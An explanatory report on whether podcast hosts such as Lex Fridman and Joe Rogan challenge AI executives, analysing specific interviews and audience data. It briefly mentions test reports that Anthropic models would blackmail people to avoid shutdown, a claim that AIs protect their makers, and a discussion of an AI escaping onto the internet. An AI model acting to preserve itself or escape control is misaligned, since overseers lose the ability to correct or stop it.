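# Do long-form podcasts give AI lab leaders an unchallenged platform?

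## 2018 to 2025: Lex Fridman's show becomes a regular stop for AI leaders

A long-form podcast is an audio or video interview show whose episodes usually run from one to several hours with little editing. The heads of companies that build advanced AI models, such as Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, regularly explain themselves on such shows. According to *Is Sam Altman Playing Us?* by rocanews, the podcast database Podchaser counted more than 40 appearances by Altman on at least 28 podcasts within three years. Many of the hosts do not call themselves journalists. Critics say the guests use these shows to spread company claims that nobody tests. Defenders answer that a long, friendly conversation shows how a powerful person reasons. People on both sides tend to conflate whether the hosts challenge their guests with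 whether the interviews change what the public thinks about AI, but even a very soft interview could persuade hardly anyone.

In an accountability interview, the interviewer tests a powerful person's claims and conduct on the public's behalf. An access interview depends on the guest's willingness to appear and return, which gives the host a reason to be gentle. Most interviews with chief executives mix the two, since newspaper reporters want access too. But a reporter shut out by a company can still write the story from documents and former employees, while a podcaster who sells the conversation has nothing to publish without the guest.

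Companies have their own reasons to prefer podcasters, who let them "go direct", or reach the public through friendly or owned channels instead of the press. Describing the practice in March 2024, Ellen Huet of Bloomberg wrote that some in the industry see traditional media as adversarial and unfairly critical, so their ideal interlocutor offers a platform, may even be a tech insider, and "isn't a journalist". Talking Biz News and Nieman Lab's *What We're Reading* (2024) both reprinted the passage.

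Judging whether a host has let a claim slide is partly subjective, so this report counts a disputed claim as unchallenged if the host doesn't then ask for evidence, offer a counter-argument, or return to a question the guest has evaded. Tone doesn't count, because a host can be warm and still ask for evidence, or be rude without asking for any.

### How the show grew

Lex Fridman is a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) who had earlier made a small video podcast, mostly with people from the judo world. He began his present show in April 2018, according to *The Idiot* (2025), Maddy Crowell's profile in the Columbia Journalism Review (CJR). At first he called it The Artificial Intelligence Podcast and interviewed scientists and academics, often for two or three hours.

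Fridman's break came from a 2019 MIT study of Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance software. The study, of which he was lead author, concluded that drivers stayed attentive while the software did the driving. Tesla was then facing controversy over how it marketed and deployed Autopilot, so the finding was welcome. Less than a week after sharing the study online, Fridman was recording an interview with Tesla's head, Elon Musk, for what became his eighteenth episode. Ainsley Harris tells this story in Fast Company Middle East's *Tech bro podcasts are obsessed with alpha men, and it's dangerous*, an essay that Fast Company printed in spring 2024. Harris adds that the study had not been peer reviewed, and that a former senior adviser at the US road-safety regulator called its methodology "deeply flawed".

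The Musk interview was short and technical, but by Crowell's account it raised Fridman's viewership from the thousands to the millions and gave him access to Silicon Valley. His guests came to include Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer; Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist; and Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI. Zuckerberg and Amodei followed. Fridman interviewed Altman in March 2023 and March 2024 and Hassabis in July 2025. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia supplies AI developers with chips, has been a guest since.

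By early 2024 Fridman had recorded more than 400 episodes. Apple and Spotify both ranked the show first in their technology category, and Harris put his following across social media at more than 8 million people. In December 2025 Crowell reported that he had close to five million subscribers on YouTube and close to a billion views in all. Those totals are a poor guide to how many people hear a given interview. A better guide is the monthly audience, which Richard Edelman, who runs the public relations firm Edelman, puts at almost 3.5 million viewers or listeners, a large number for two-hour conversations about technology.

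### The charge, and the loop behind it

Criticism of the show grew with its audience. In April 2023, Business Insider published Julia Black's *Peace, love, and Hitler*, whose full headline called the podcast a "safe space for the anti-woke tech elite". The article also depicted Fridman as playing up his MIT credentials to gain access. (MIT's press office told Crowell that Fridman has had an affiliation there since 2015 and is currently a research scientist.) In December 2023, Elizabeth Lopatto called Fridman "a softball interviewer" in *Jeff Bezos wants Elon Musk to know Blue Origin is serious now*, an article for The Verge. Lopatto made the remark in passing while explaining why Bezos had chosen this show to promote his rocket company, and thought the soft questions and the show's following among the tech elite were both part of the reason. Huet's article the next spring extended the criticism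 from one host to an industry strategy.

Crowell's profile makes this charge most fully and explains most clearly how the show keeps attracting prominent guests. Siobhan McHugh, a podcast scholar at the University of Wollongong in Australia, told CJR that Fridman helps his subjects present the sides of themselves they would like to highlight. That gets him access to significant figures, who bring more listeners. The larger audience makes the show more attractive to the next famous guest, who has also seen how the previous one was treated. Crowell adds that leaders who can polish their image before a larger audience than a newspaper offers have less reason to submit to serious questioning anywhere. Semafor's media podcast *Mixed Signals* (2024) raised much the same worry with the investor and podcast host Jason Calacanis after Zuckerberg gave a live interview to the Acquired podcast in a San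 Francisco arena. Its hosts wanted to know who wins and who loses "when hard questions are optional".

The Musk episode fits this loop well, since he came on the show days after a favourable study. Fridman had interviewed him four times by November 2023. But guests may come mainly for the audience. A public relations executive told Edelman that Fridman is the choice for reaching engineers or "tech intellectuals", and the same executive sends clients to other shows to reach entrepreneurs. If so, gentle questions are a bonus. The two explanations are hard to separate, because the shows with the audience that AI companies want are often the gentle ones too. At least one critic also has a competing interest. The mainstream journalist who told Edelman that podcasters "don't ask tough questions" also said that podcasters and reporters compete for the same eyeballs.

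Fridman replies that critics hold him to the standards of a job he does not do. "I'm not a journalist nor a documentary filmmaker," he has told listeners, calling himself a fellow human being who tries to understand other people and sometimes brings a camera. This seems a sincere description of his aims, but it does not quite answer the objection. If a chief executive gives two hours to Fridman and none to a reporter, the public has lost something, whatever Fridman calls himself. He declined to speak to Crowell or a fact-checker for the profile.

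Bhaskar Sunkara offers a better defence. Sunkara, the founding editor of the socialist magazine Jacobin and president of The Nation, is not a natural ally of tech executives, though he has been a guest on the show and enjoyed it. He told CJR that when speakers talk at length on their own terms, "one can glean a lot about people's worldviews", and that he sees as much value in this as in a combative interview. He also thinks people can listen to someone without being convinced. Nathan J. Robinson, the editor of Current Affairs, told Crowell that the host has a duty to challenge falsehoods because the audience will not necessarily recognise propaganda. The two disagree mostly about how well listeners can judge what they hear. Sunkara's view is more plausible for a guest's character and outlook, which come through over two hours, than for a factual claim about events inside a private company,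 which listeners cannot check.

Crowell's examples of falsehoods left standing come from political guests. When Donald Trump called Kamala Harris a communist, Fridman objected, then said that her father was a Marxist, which was also false, and the conversation moved on. He stayed silent while Benjamin Netanyahu defended Israeli settlements in the West Bank, and he nodded along when Robert F. Kennedy Jr. described the CIA as the world's biggest funder of journalism. Crowell names several AI leaders among the guests but quotes no claim about AI that Fridman should have caught, and Lopatto was writing about rockets. A host might know too little about the West Bank to challenge a guest on it but still be able to question someone about machine learning, which is Fridman's own field, so the charge about AI needs separate evidence.

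### The second Altman interview, March 2024

Sam Altman made his second appearance on the show four months after OpenAI's board fired him. The board had said publicly that he was not consistently candid with it, but within days he was back in charge and most of the board had been replaced. Musk was suing the company by the time of the interview. Altman had a good deal to explain, and Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Sam Altman* records nearly two hours of him explaining it.

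Fridman starts by asking Altman to take him through the firing. Altman describes how it felt, calling it the most painful professional experience of his life and saying that at times he thought it would be "one of the worst things to ever happen for AI safety". A few minutes later Fridman asks how deep and rigorous the board's deliberation was. Altman doesn't answer directly, saying instead that the board members were well-meaning on the whole and that people under time pressure make suboptimal decisions. Fridman then asks whether the board had too much power, a question already framed in Altman's favor.

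Fridman never asks what the board accused Altman of, or whether it was true, though he spends so long on that weekend that Altman protests that OpenAI is really about "the other seven years". Fridman stays on the subject, but asks whether Altman could sleep, what the low points were, and what he admires about a colleague. He does ask what Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, who was involved in the events, had seen that might have worried him. Altman says only that Sutskever had not seen artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities. The audience hears only Altman's account, in which a decent but inexperienced board buckled under pressure. By the test above, that is an important unchallenged claim.

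A week later, Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows AI closely, questioned part of Altman's account in a long commentary, *On Lex Fridman's Second Podcast with Altman*. If Altman feared for AI safety that weekend, Mowshowitz asked, why did he not back a different successor and let the company settle? He concluded that Altman had been willing to put safety at risk to keep power. That is a stretch, since Altman may have thought his own return was the safest outcome. A follow-up question during the interview could have clarified which it was. The episode partly supports Sunkara, because the long answer gave an attentive critic something to work with. But Mowshowitz was asking his newsletter's readers, and Altman was not there to reply.

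The exchange on power went better. Fridman says that whoever builds AGI first gets a lot of power, then asks a hard question: "Do you trust yourself with that much power?" After a pause, Altman gives an answer with some substance. He says no one person should have total control over OpenAI or AGI. He concedes that the board had the legal ability to fire him but that "in practice, it didn't quite work", which he calls a governance failure of its own kind. A press release would be unlikely to include that concession. He adds that he has never wanted super-voting control of the company and that governments need to set rules.

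Fridman thanks Altman and calls his answer "really powerful" and insightful. He starts to make a counter-argument, that people can manipulate the masses into overriding a board, but immediately offers a "much more positive version" in which the people keep a check on the board. Altman agrees that balance of power is a good thing. Altman has made a real and useful admission, but Fridman does not pursue it. He does not ask what would have to change for the board to be able to fire Altman next time, or point out that Altman has not said whether he trusts himself.

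Fridman did follow up on Q*, a rumoured OpenAI research project. After a running joke about a secret nuclear facility, he asked directly what Q* was, and Altman said the company was not ready to talk about it. Fridman pointed out that this answer "means there's something to talk about", and Altman then said that OpenAI regarded better reasoning in its systems as an important direction but had not "cracked the code yet". Declining to discuss unreleased research is not a disputed claim, so Fridman had nothing to challenge there. He could have challenged Altman's aside that OpenAI is bad at keeping secrets, having just spent twenty minutes on the November events. As Zvi noted, many details of those events were still unknown, so the company could evidently keep some secrets.

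Two more exchanges bear more directly on AI policy. Fridman asks whether training AI on copyrighted work is, or should be, fair use, the American legal doctrine that permits some copying without permission. Altman replies that the underlying question is whether people who create valuable data deserve some way to get compensated, and he says yes. That question is easier for him, because his answer commits OpenAI to nothing in particular, while courts were going to decide the question Fridman asked. Fridman responds by mentioning the music industry's move from CDs to Napster to Spotify. He later says that artists are frightened, and Altman compares them to the artists who worried about photography, but neither man returns to the legal question.

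The other exchange concerns losing control of AGI. Altman says it is not his top worry. Fridman asks why not, and whether he could be surprised. Altman grants that he could, and that the problem needs work. When Fridman asks about a system that escapes onto the internet, Altman calls it a "theatrical risk". He says many well-meaning safety researchers got "super-hung up on this one problem", without much progress in his view, and crowded other serious risks out of the discussion. Many of those researchers would dispute all of this, but Fridman moves on to ask why Altman does not use capital letters in his tweets. A prepared opponent would have been most useful here. Zvi, who was mostly happy with the interview, found this passage "strategically hostile" to people worried about loss of control.

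Zvi's overall verdict was still favourable. Fridman asked harder questions and went deeper than Zvi expected, and Zvi believed he got many genuine answers. Zvi judged him by how good an interview a host can get "while still getting interviews", and thought this one might be close to the best possible given Fridman's skills. He called it "an iterated game" because Altman and Fridman are friends and Altman would probably be back.

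That is McHugh's loop, described by someone who accepts it. The friendships show in the Lex Fridman Podcast transcript. Fridman attributes Musk's lawsuit to "our mutual friend Elon" and asks to what degree Musk has a point, which is a fair question for a defendant. Within minutes he volunteers that he does not think the suit is legally serious. Zvi thought two hours with Dwarkesh Patel, a younger podcaster known for heavy preparation, would have been "far more juicy". If Zvi is right, much of the softness comes from Fridman, and the long format allows much harder questions than he asked.

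## 2023 to 2026: Joe Rogan, other popular shows and public opinion about AI

Lex Fridman's listeners have usually chosen to hear about technology, but most of Joe Rogan's have not. Rogan is a comedian and martial arts commentator who interviews AI executives as well as fighters, comedians and politicians, in episodes that last about three hours. Altman appeared on his show in 2023, Zuckerberg in January 2025 and Jensen Huang later that year. Marc Andreessen has appeared at least three times, in July 2023, November 2024 and May 2026. Andreessen doesn't run an AI lab, but he has a large stake in AI policy because his venture capital firm, Andreessen Horowitz, has backed Musk's xAI, the French developer Mistral and the chatbot company Character.AI.

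Guests sometimes tell Rogan more than they need to. In the July 2023 episode, Andreessen said he could have two conversations about AI with the "exact same person" in Washington, and that they went very differently depending on whether China came up (Fortune, 2023). When it did not, he said, the government hated the tech companies and wanted to damage them. He was telling a mass audience which argument works on officials. This supports Sunkara's case for letting people talk, since an attentive listener learns something about how Andreessen lobbies.

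### Altman on Theo Von's show

Altman's hour and a half with the comedian Theo Von in July 2025 shows why executives might like such hosts. Harvey (2025) wrote an admiring account of it, *Sam Altman's Most Honest AI Interview Ever Is Wild*, for the trade site eWeek. Von asked whether tech leaders are "a little autistic", and Altman said that on the whole they probably are. Altman also said his baby son would never be smarter than an AI, compared the mood among AI researchers to that of the Manhattan Project scientists, and said he was "very afraid" of the surveillance that AI would lead governments to demand.

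Altman also promoted OpenAI's products and interests. He said that GPT-5, which OpenAI had not yet released, had answered a question he could not, and that this left him feeling useless. The story may well be true, but listeners could not check it, and it was good advertising for the model. He also promoted an agent that could book restaurants and buy things. And he called for a new legal privilege for conversations with AI, like the one that protects what a patient tells a therapist, because a court could make OpenAI hand over a user's secrets. Such a privilege would protect users, but it would probably also let OpenAI withhold some embarrassing chats when people sue it. A reporter might have asked Altman about that.

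Harvey contrasted all this with the "rehearsed talking points" of other chief executives. When Altman said that "no one knows what happens next", Harvey concluded that the people building AI are working it out as they go, like everyone else. Harvey came away with a view of Altman's character more than a new belief about AI. This is one friendly writer's reaction, but it suggests that a soft interview can improve a guest's image, and that admitting uncertainty can be good publicity even when it is sincere.

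### What Andreessen said Biden's officials told him

On 26 November 2024, three weeks after Donald Trump won the presidential election, Andreessen told Rogan that his meetings with the Biden administration that spring were the most alarming he had ever attended. He said the officials planned "full government control" of AI and would allow only a small number of large companies, which the government would completely regulate and control. He said they told him and his colleagues "don't even start startups", because they would not permit one to succeed.

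Inside Analysis quotes the exchange. Rogan first asked, "What kind of… Can you talk about it?", which at least invited detail. After that he replied "Wow", "Wow!" and "Oh, my God", then asked what a person does after leaving such a meeting. Andreessen answered, "You endorse Donald Trump." Rogan did not ask in this exchange who the officials were, whether anyone took notes, or whether the officials were announcing a policy or predicting how the market would turn out. By this report's test, the claim went unchallenged. Rogan had reason to challenge it, since Andreessen invests in start-ups, had published a manifesto against regulating AI a year before the meetings, and had backed the winning candidate.

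Andreessen had told the story before, with an important difference. Fortune (2024) reported in July that he and his business partner, Ben Horowitz, were alarmed by Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, which they thought would let a few giant companies dominate the field. The two men had warned officials that regulating the technology itself, rather than its uses, might lead to bans on kinds of mathematics. According to them, an official replied, "verbatim", that "we classified whole entire areas of physics in the nuclear era" and could do so again. The reply is startling and, if quoted correctly, explains much of Andreessen's alarm.

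But in the same July account he also asked, "Is this ignorance or is this malevolence?", wondering whether officials didn't understand that they were creating a cartel or were doing it deliberately. If senior officials had told him in the spring that they would allow only two or three companies and no start-ups, he already knew the answer, though the question may have been rhetorical. Still, between July and November his account changed from a policy that might produce a cartel to officials telling him in person that there would be one, and a host who had read the July version could have asked why.

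### How others answered the claim

The journalist Bari Weiss interviewed Andreessen on her podcast, Honestly, in December 2024, where he repeated that AI start-ups were "not going to be allowed to exist". Fox Business' *ChatGPT CEO talks Elon Musk feud, criticizes Biden admin AI regulation* recounts that she then raised the claim with Altman, after asking him whether big AI firms wanted regulation to keep out smaller rivals. According to TechCrunch, Altman replied that he had been in a room with the administration and other companies and had never heard anything like a plan to let only a few firms build AI and then give them orders.

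Altman's denial is hard to weigh. OpenAI would surely have been one of the two or three favoured companies, so he had a reason to deny that anyone had offered it the position. But he was criticising Biden's approach to AI at the time and had nothing obvious to gain by defending an outgoing administration. Either way, he could speak only for the meetings he attended.

Ben Buchanan, who had advised Biden's White House on AI, responded to Andreessen's account in March 2025 on Ezra Klein's podcast for The New York Times. Klein played him a recording of Andreessen, which is included in Metacast's transcript of the episode, *The Government Knows AGI is Coming*. In this version, Andreessen dated the meeting to May 2024 and said the officials were describing what they would do in a second Biden term. Klein asked Buchanan whether he had been part of that conversation, and Buchanan said he had met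 Andreessen once. When Klein asked whether the description fitted their meeting, Buchanan said that Andreessen had raised concerns about start-ups and competitiveness. Buchanan then turned to the administration's record.

The record counts against the claim. Buchanan pointed out that the executive order had a long section on competition, and that the government's rules for buying AI called for a wide variety of vendors. He said the only thing close to regulation was a demand that companies share the results of their safety tests, which applied only to the top couple of labs, some of which disliked it. Andreessen had also quoted officials as saying that the days of releasing code freely on the internet were over. Yet about two months after the May meeting, the administration published a report that found no evidence yet to justify restricting open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone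 can download.

None of this settles what the officials told Andreessen. Buchanan never flatly denied the account, and Klein did not press him for a yes or no. If the officials were talking about a second term, which never came, their first-term record cannot refute Andreessen. Buchanan said he thought the rising cost of building the best models would push the industry towards big companies whatever the government did, and that the administration had been pushing the other way. This may explain the disagreement, because an investor in start-ups could have heard a prediction that only two or three firms would survive as a statement of intent. The most likely explanation is that Andreessen heard something that really worried him and then told Rogan a stronger version.

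### Where the claim went next

The interview reached many people as clips. A blogger at Power Line (2024) had never listened to Rogan, mostly because the episodes last three hours. Then a very short clip of Andreessen on X, which included the line about endorsing Trump, intrigued the blogger enough to find the full episode and watch it over a couple of days. Most people who see a clip presumably do not watch the whole interview, so the usual defence of long interviews, that length gives context, does not apply to much of the audience. The clip also circulated without the later answers from Altman and Buchanan.

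Fifteen months later, David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, used the claim against Anthropic. On 27 February 2026 Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, in a dispute over its limits on military use. Two days later Sacks responded to the video of Andreessen's conversation with Weiss. He wrote "True" and added that Biden's AI staff had gone to work for Anthropic as soon as the administration ended. MRC Free Speech America (2026), a conservative campaign group that endorsed the attack, reported that the post had nearly 60 million views. X counts a view each time a post appears on a screen, so far fewer people took anything in. Even so, the figure is much larger than Fridman's monthly audience. The group's article repeated Andreessen's account as established fact and mentioned neither Altman's contradiction nor Buchanan's reply.

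The order of events suggests that the Rogan interview did not change American AI policy. By July 2024, Andreessen and Horowitz had discussed AI with Trump over dinner. On their own show, which Techdirt's *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI* transcribes, they read out and praised his promise to repeal Biden's executive order. Trump made that promise four months before the Rogan interview, which aired after he had won the election. He rescinded the order on his first day back in office.

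Andreessen also had better ways to reach officials than a podcast. The Revolving Door Project, a group that campaigns against corporate influence in government, notes that in December 2024 he described spending "half" his time at Mar-a-Lago, Trump's Florida home, helping with appointments and policy. It also cites Bloomberg's reporting that his firm helped shape Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws, and that a former White House official said the firm's chief lobbyist had a veto over AI proposals. The group is hostile to Andreessen, but the claim about Mar-a-Lago was his own boast. The interviews probably did less to decide policy than to give officials a vivid story they could later use to justify it. Sacks could have learned Andreessen's views without a podcast, but the podcast gave him a recording to post.

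### How many people listen, and what they believe

Podcasts have become a common source of news in the United States, but not the main one. In August 2025, Pew Research Center surveyed 5,153 American adults, recruited by random sampling of home addresses. It found that 54% had listened to a podcast in the previous year, up from 49% in 2022. 32% got news from podcasts at least sometimes, up from 22% in 2020, but only 10% did so often. The Jerusalem Post (2025) reported that 64% of those surveyed got news at least sometimes from websites and apps, twice the share for podcasts.

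The audience is fairly young. Radio Ink's *Pew* puts the split in that survey at 39% of adults under 50 and 24% of those 50 and over. Edison Research, cited by Pew in 2026, found that podcasts took 40% of the time Americans aged 13 and over spent on spoken-word audio in 2025, narrowly ahead of talk radio at 39%. These figures cover all kinds of podcasts, and a listener who hears Altman discuss fatherhood with a comedian may not count it as news.

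An earlier Pew survey, summarised in Axios' *Americans mostly believe news they hear on podcasts* (2023), found that 87% of people who heard news on podcasts expected it to be mostly accurate. That makes Robinson's worry about unchallenged falsehoods more serious, because an audience that expects accuracy has less reason to check. But people presumably choose podcasts whose hosts they already trust. They can also expect a show to be mostly accurate without believing a particular guest's account of a private meeting.

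To measure persuasion, a researcher would have to randomly assign people to hear either the Rogan exchange or a version in which the host asks who made the claim and what proof there is. Comparing the groups' beliefs a few weeks later would show whether leaving out those questions made a difference. Audience surveys cannot show this, however large they are. The Power Line blogger's interest shows that a clip can lead someone to an argument, which is agenda-setting, but it doesn't show that the argument changed his mind.

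Public opinion is a rougher test. If these interviews were powerful advertisements for AI, opinion of it should have improved as they multiplied, but it does not seem to have. Even Andreessen's own firm describes him as optimistic about AI "despite growing public fear around automation and surveillance" on its page for his latest Rogan appearance, *Marc Andreessen on AI, California, and the Future of America* (Andreessen and Rogan, 2026). By September 2026, Berkowitz (2026) was writing in Axios, in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, that data centers were unpopular and that people were panicking about doom.

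This is decent evidence against the idea that friendly interviews can make a country like AI, but weaker evidence that they have no influence. Opinion might have been worse without the interviews, and people also judge AI by its effects on their jobs, their electricity bills and their children's schoolwork. More importantly, the lab leaders expressed fear as well as optimism. Altman told Von's audience that he feared mass surveillance and harm to mental health, and Amodei has warned of catastrophe for years. Some listeners may be afraid of AI partly because they believed these warnings.

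### The slowdown call of September 2026

The largest public argument about AI in 2026 started with a resignation, not a podcast. On Wednesday 9 September, Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned publicly, warning that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. That Saturday, Amodei called for the industry to slow down. According to Shalev's *THREE AIs ADMIT ON AIR THEY PROTECT THEIR MAKERS* (2026), Amodei made the call on CBS, and Altman and Musk agreed within hours.

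That account leaves out the essay that Musk and Altman were answering. Amodei did tell CBS that AI's growth was a "warning sign that we need to slow down" (CBS News, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says "exponential" growth of AI*, 2026). But he also made that call in an essay on his own website, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which Berkowitz says went up at 10 a.m. Eastern on 12 September. Musk quoted the essay on X an hour later and wrote "Dario is right." Altman agreed there at 12:30, and Hassabis agreed more cautiously at 7 p.m. Amodei's interview with Jo Ling Kent on CBS's "Sunday Morning" aired the next day (CBS News, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, 2026). He had made a related point on the network in November 2025, when he told Anderson Cooper on "60 Minutes" that he was uncomfortable with AI companies' leaders deciding the technology's future (Rogelberg, *‘I’m deeply uncomfortable’*, 2026).

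So Amodei published an essay without going through an editor or interviewer, and used television to publicize it. This was a sensible choice for a 3,800-word policy argument, because he could control every sentence and readers could quote and dispute it line by line. The episode counts against any strong claim that podcasts decide what the country argues about. In *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*, published the day the essay appeared, Berkowitz (2026) credited Coxon's resignation with bringing the safety debate to the wider public that week.

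Podcasts may still have mattered, because an audience can become ready for an idea somewhere other than where it is announced. Years of interviews had made Amodei, Altman and Musk familiar to millions of people, which is partly why their agreement made news. The interviews had also made the idea of an AI catastrophe familiar. It is very hard to say how much of that familiarity came from podcasts and how much came from newspapers, films or using the products.

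Critics quickly answered the essay in writing. The venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya wrote on X that Amodei was making a case to "stop open source" and concentrate power in Anthropic. Sacks challenged the companies to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that otherwise the call was "just another bid for regulatory capture" or an election stunt. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), published by Tech Policy Press five days after the essay, gave a fuller reply. Dave Karpf, who often analyzes tech executives' manifestos, agreed with Amodei that a commercial race makes the risks worse. But he pointed out that Anthropic was winning that race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and asked whether the industry should be allowed to police itself. Any interviewer could have asked Amodei that question directly, and listeners would have heard him answer or avoid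 it.

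## 2023 to 2026: critics of AI hype and podcasts hosted by journalists

Fridman and Rogan do not claim to be journalists, but Ed Zitron thinks most journalists do no better at challenging AI executives. Zitron writes the newsletter Where's Your Ed At and hosts the podcast Better Offline, both hostile to the AI industry. In *Have you ever heard Sam Altman speak?*, published in the newsletter in June 2025, he argues that executives talk in grand, vague phrases because nobody in the media stops them to ask "wait, what does that mean?"

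### Vague answers and the headlines made from them

One of Zitron's examples is an answer that Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, gave on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast. In Zitron's paraphrase, Patel asked how Microsoft would get to $130 billion in AI revenue through AGI. Nadella replied that the first thing to look for was economic growth. He said rich countries were growing at about 2%, or roughly zero after inflation, and "the real benchmark is: the world growing at 10%". Zitron concludes that Nadella said nothing at all.

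That goes too far. Nadella offered a standard that anyone could later use to judge AI, and he dismissed companies' own announcements of AGI as "nonsensical benchmark hacking". But he did not say where Microsoft's money would come from, and Patel could easily have asked what the company would earn if growth stayed at 2%. Zitron does not quote Patel's next question, so his example doesn't show that Nadella went unchallenged.

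Zitron mostly wants reporters to ask about money. By his count, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Google planned $327 billion of capital spending in 2025, against about $18 billion in AI revenue, even including what OpenAI paid Microsoft for computing. The comparison is harsh, because data centres earn money over several years and not all of them serve AI. He also asks whether the Japanese investor SoftBank ever spent the $3 billion a year it was supposed to spend on OpenAI's software. These are good questions for an interview, because a chief executive knows the answers and a listener can tell when he avoids them.

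In another essay, Where's Your Ed At's *Sincerity Wins The War*, Zitron attacks Axios for its report of Amodei's forecast that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. Zitron complains that Amodei gave no data and that Axios simply wrote down what Amodei said. A forecast from someone who sees unreleased models is worth reporting, but readers need to know whether it rests on a study, test results or a hunch.

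In *"CEO Said A Thing!" Journalism*, Karl Bode, a freelance reporter who used to cover telecoms, uses the title phrase for stories that repeat an executive's claims with no context, correction or challenge. Under his four mock rules for writing one, the reporter must never challenge the executive directly, mention his earlier false promises, quote an independent expert, or go back later to see whether the claim came true. Roush (2026) shared the essay with other business reporters in *The problem with “CEO says” journalism* in March 2026. By then, Bode had plenty of examples, including a Fortune headline in which Altman calls Gen Z the luckiest kids in history.

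Most of Bode's examples are headlines, which don't show whether the articles quote an expert further down. But his rules explain how an uncritical podcast can affect people who never hear it. A reporter can turn one striking sentence from a two-hour episode into a story within minutes, without calling anyone, and if the host didn't ask for evidence, the recording will have none to quote.

Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and Alex Hanna, a sociologist at the Distributed AI Research Institute, think the problem starts with the vocabulary. Their book *The AI Con* (2025) treats "artificial intelligence" as a marketing term for a jumble of technologies. A reporter who writes that a system "understands" or "thinks" has accepted much of the sales pitch before checking anything. They tell readers to ask what the system automates, what goes into it and what comes out. Readers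 should also ask who tested it and how, whether the seller describes it as if it were a person, who benefits, and who gets hurt and what those people can do about it. A podcast host with no technical training could ask a guest any of these questions.

Bender and Hanna also criticize the industry's own writing on their podcast, Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000. In the episode *Manifesting the End of Tech Bro Manifestos* (2026), they went through long blog posts by Bill Gates and Mark Zuckerberg about superhuman AI. Bender also used the podcast to praise the reporter Karen Hao for how she handled a leaked paper that Bender had written with Timnit Gebru, who lost her job at Google over it. Hao asked the authors for the paper instead of relying on the leak, and told Bender that she wanted to see what had upset Google so much. Hao could do that work without interviewing Google's chief executive.

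### Whether warnings of doom are hype

Bender and Hanna count warnings of catastrophe as hype too. In *The AI Con* they argue that people who promise AI will fix everything and people who fear it will kill everyone both assume that AI will soon be immensely powerful. That assumption helps sell it and draws attention away from harms that are already happening, such as bad automated decisions about welfare or policing.

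Zitron takes a similar view of news reports that Anthropic's models would "blackmail" people to avoid being switched off. He says the company obviously prompted the models to do it, and that reporters who covered the story uncritically should be ashamed. Anthropic did construct the scenario as a test, and stories that leave this out are misleading. But advertising seems an odd explanation for why a company would publish a finding that its own product may threaten customers.

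For years, most of the companies with the most AI to sell played down fears about it, which is a better reply to the general argument that fear sells AI. In 2016, Zuckerberg called fears of an AI takeover "more hysterical" than valid. Jeff Bezos of Amazon said in 2018 that the idea of an AI overlord was overhyped. Nadella told WIRED in June 2023 that he was "not at all worried" about AGI showing up. Later that year Jensen Huang, who has probably gained more from the AI boom than anyone, told The New Yorker that AI worked no differently from a microwave oven.

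The warnings came from the heads of younger companies. Platformer's *Sam Altman’s second thoughts* reports that Altman wrote in a 2015 blog post that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and that he, Hassabis and Amodei all signed a 2023 statement on the risk of extinction. Altman wrote the post before he helped found OpenAI later that year, so he was not yet advertising its products. By November 2023 he was saying that he did not think everyone would go extinct. This change fits poorly with the theory that the warnings were marketing, because he had far more to sell by then.

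This evidence suggests that not all such warnings are marketing. Some still may be, because a start-up competing for attention and researchers has different incentives from a company that sells office software to banks. The pattern has also weakened. According to Holmes, in *Is Anthropic Making Claude Too Human to Control?*, Amodei's call for a slowdown in September 2026 drew similar calls from the leaders of OpenAI and Microsoft, and only subtle disagreement from Zuckerberg. Microsoft's call may have been self-interested, since the company had by then started to train its own frontier models, but AI had also become much more capable, which would worry a sincere person. A warning can serve the speaker's interests and still be true, so an interviewer should ask what evidence supports it, just as with a promise.

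### What the critics said about AI itself

Some of Zitron's judgements about the technology now look wrong. Altman had told his brother Jack on a podcast that AI would "discover new science" within five to ten years, which Zitron called complete nonsense in the June 2025 essay. He also wrote that reasoning models do not reason, and that Altman was nowhere near delivering a working agent, meaning a program that carries out tasks by itself. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics, which about 10,000 AI agents had found in 88 hours, as Live Science reported that month.

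Bender and Hanna treated that result mainly as a dispute over credit. Their Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000 show notes link to a statement by the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster under the heading "Fresh AI Hell", and describe it as being about OpenAI trying to take credit for his work. OpenAI denies having seen his unpublished work. The dispute is not evidence that AI cannot do mathematics. Buckmaster was working with a researcher at Anthropic, and the further proof they released in November relied heavily on AI.

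None of this excuses the interview that Zitron complained about. Altman supported his prediction of new science with something he had heard from biologists, one of whom supposedly said that the model had made "a fundamental leap". His brother did not ask which biologist, or what the leap was. Altman turned out to be right, but a listener in June 2025 had no way to tell his forecast from an empty one. Zitron's questions about cost and revenue also remain open, since proving a theorem does not bring in the money to pay for a data centre.

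But Zitron habitually treats vague speech as stupidity, so he quotes a useful admission from Altman only to laugh at the conversation. Altman, who sells ChatGPT, admitted that nobody could yet tell it to figure out new physics and expect it to work.

The critics have interests as well. WIRED's *The Many Sides of Ed Zitron* describes Zitron's other career in public relations, where he works with company founders. Some sceptics call their opponents self-interested liars, though it is usually quicker to check the opponents' claims. Luu finds this habit so tiresome that he lists his own investments in *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record*. They are mostly ordinary index funds.

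### Altman on Hard Fork

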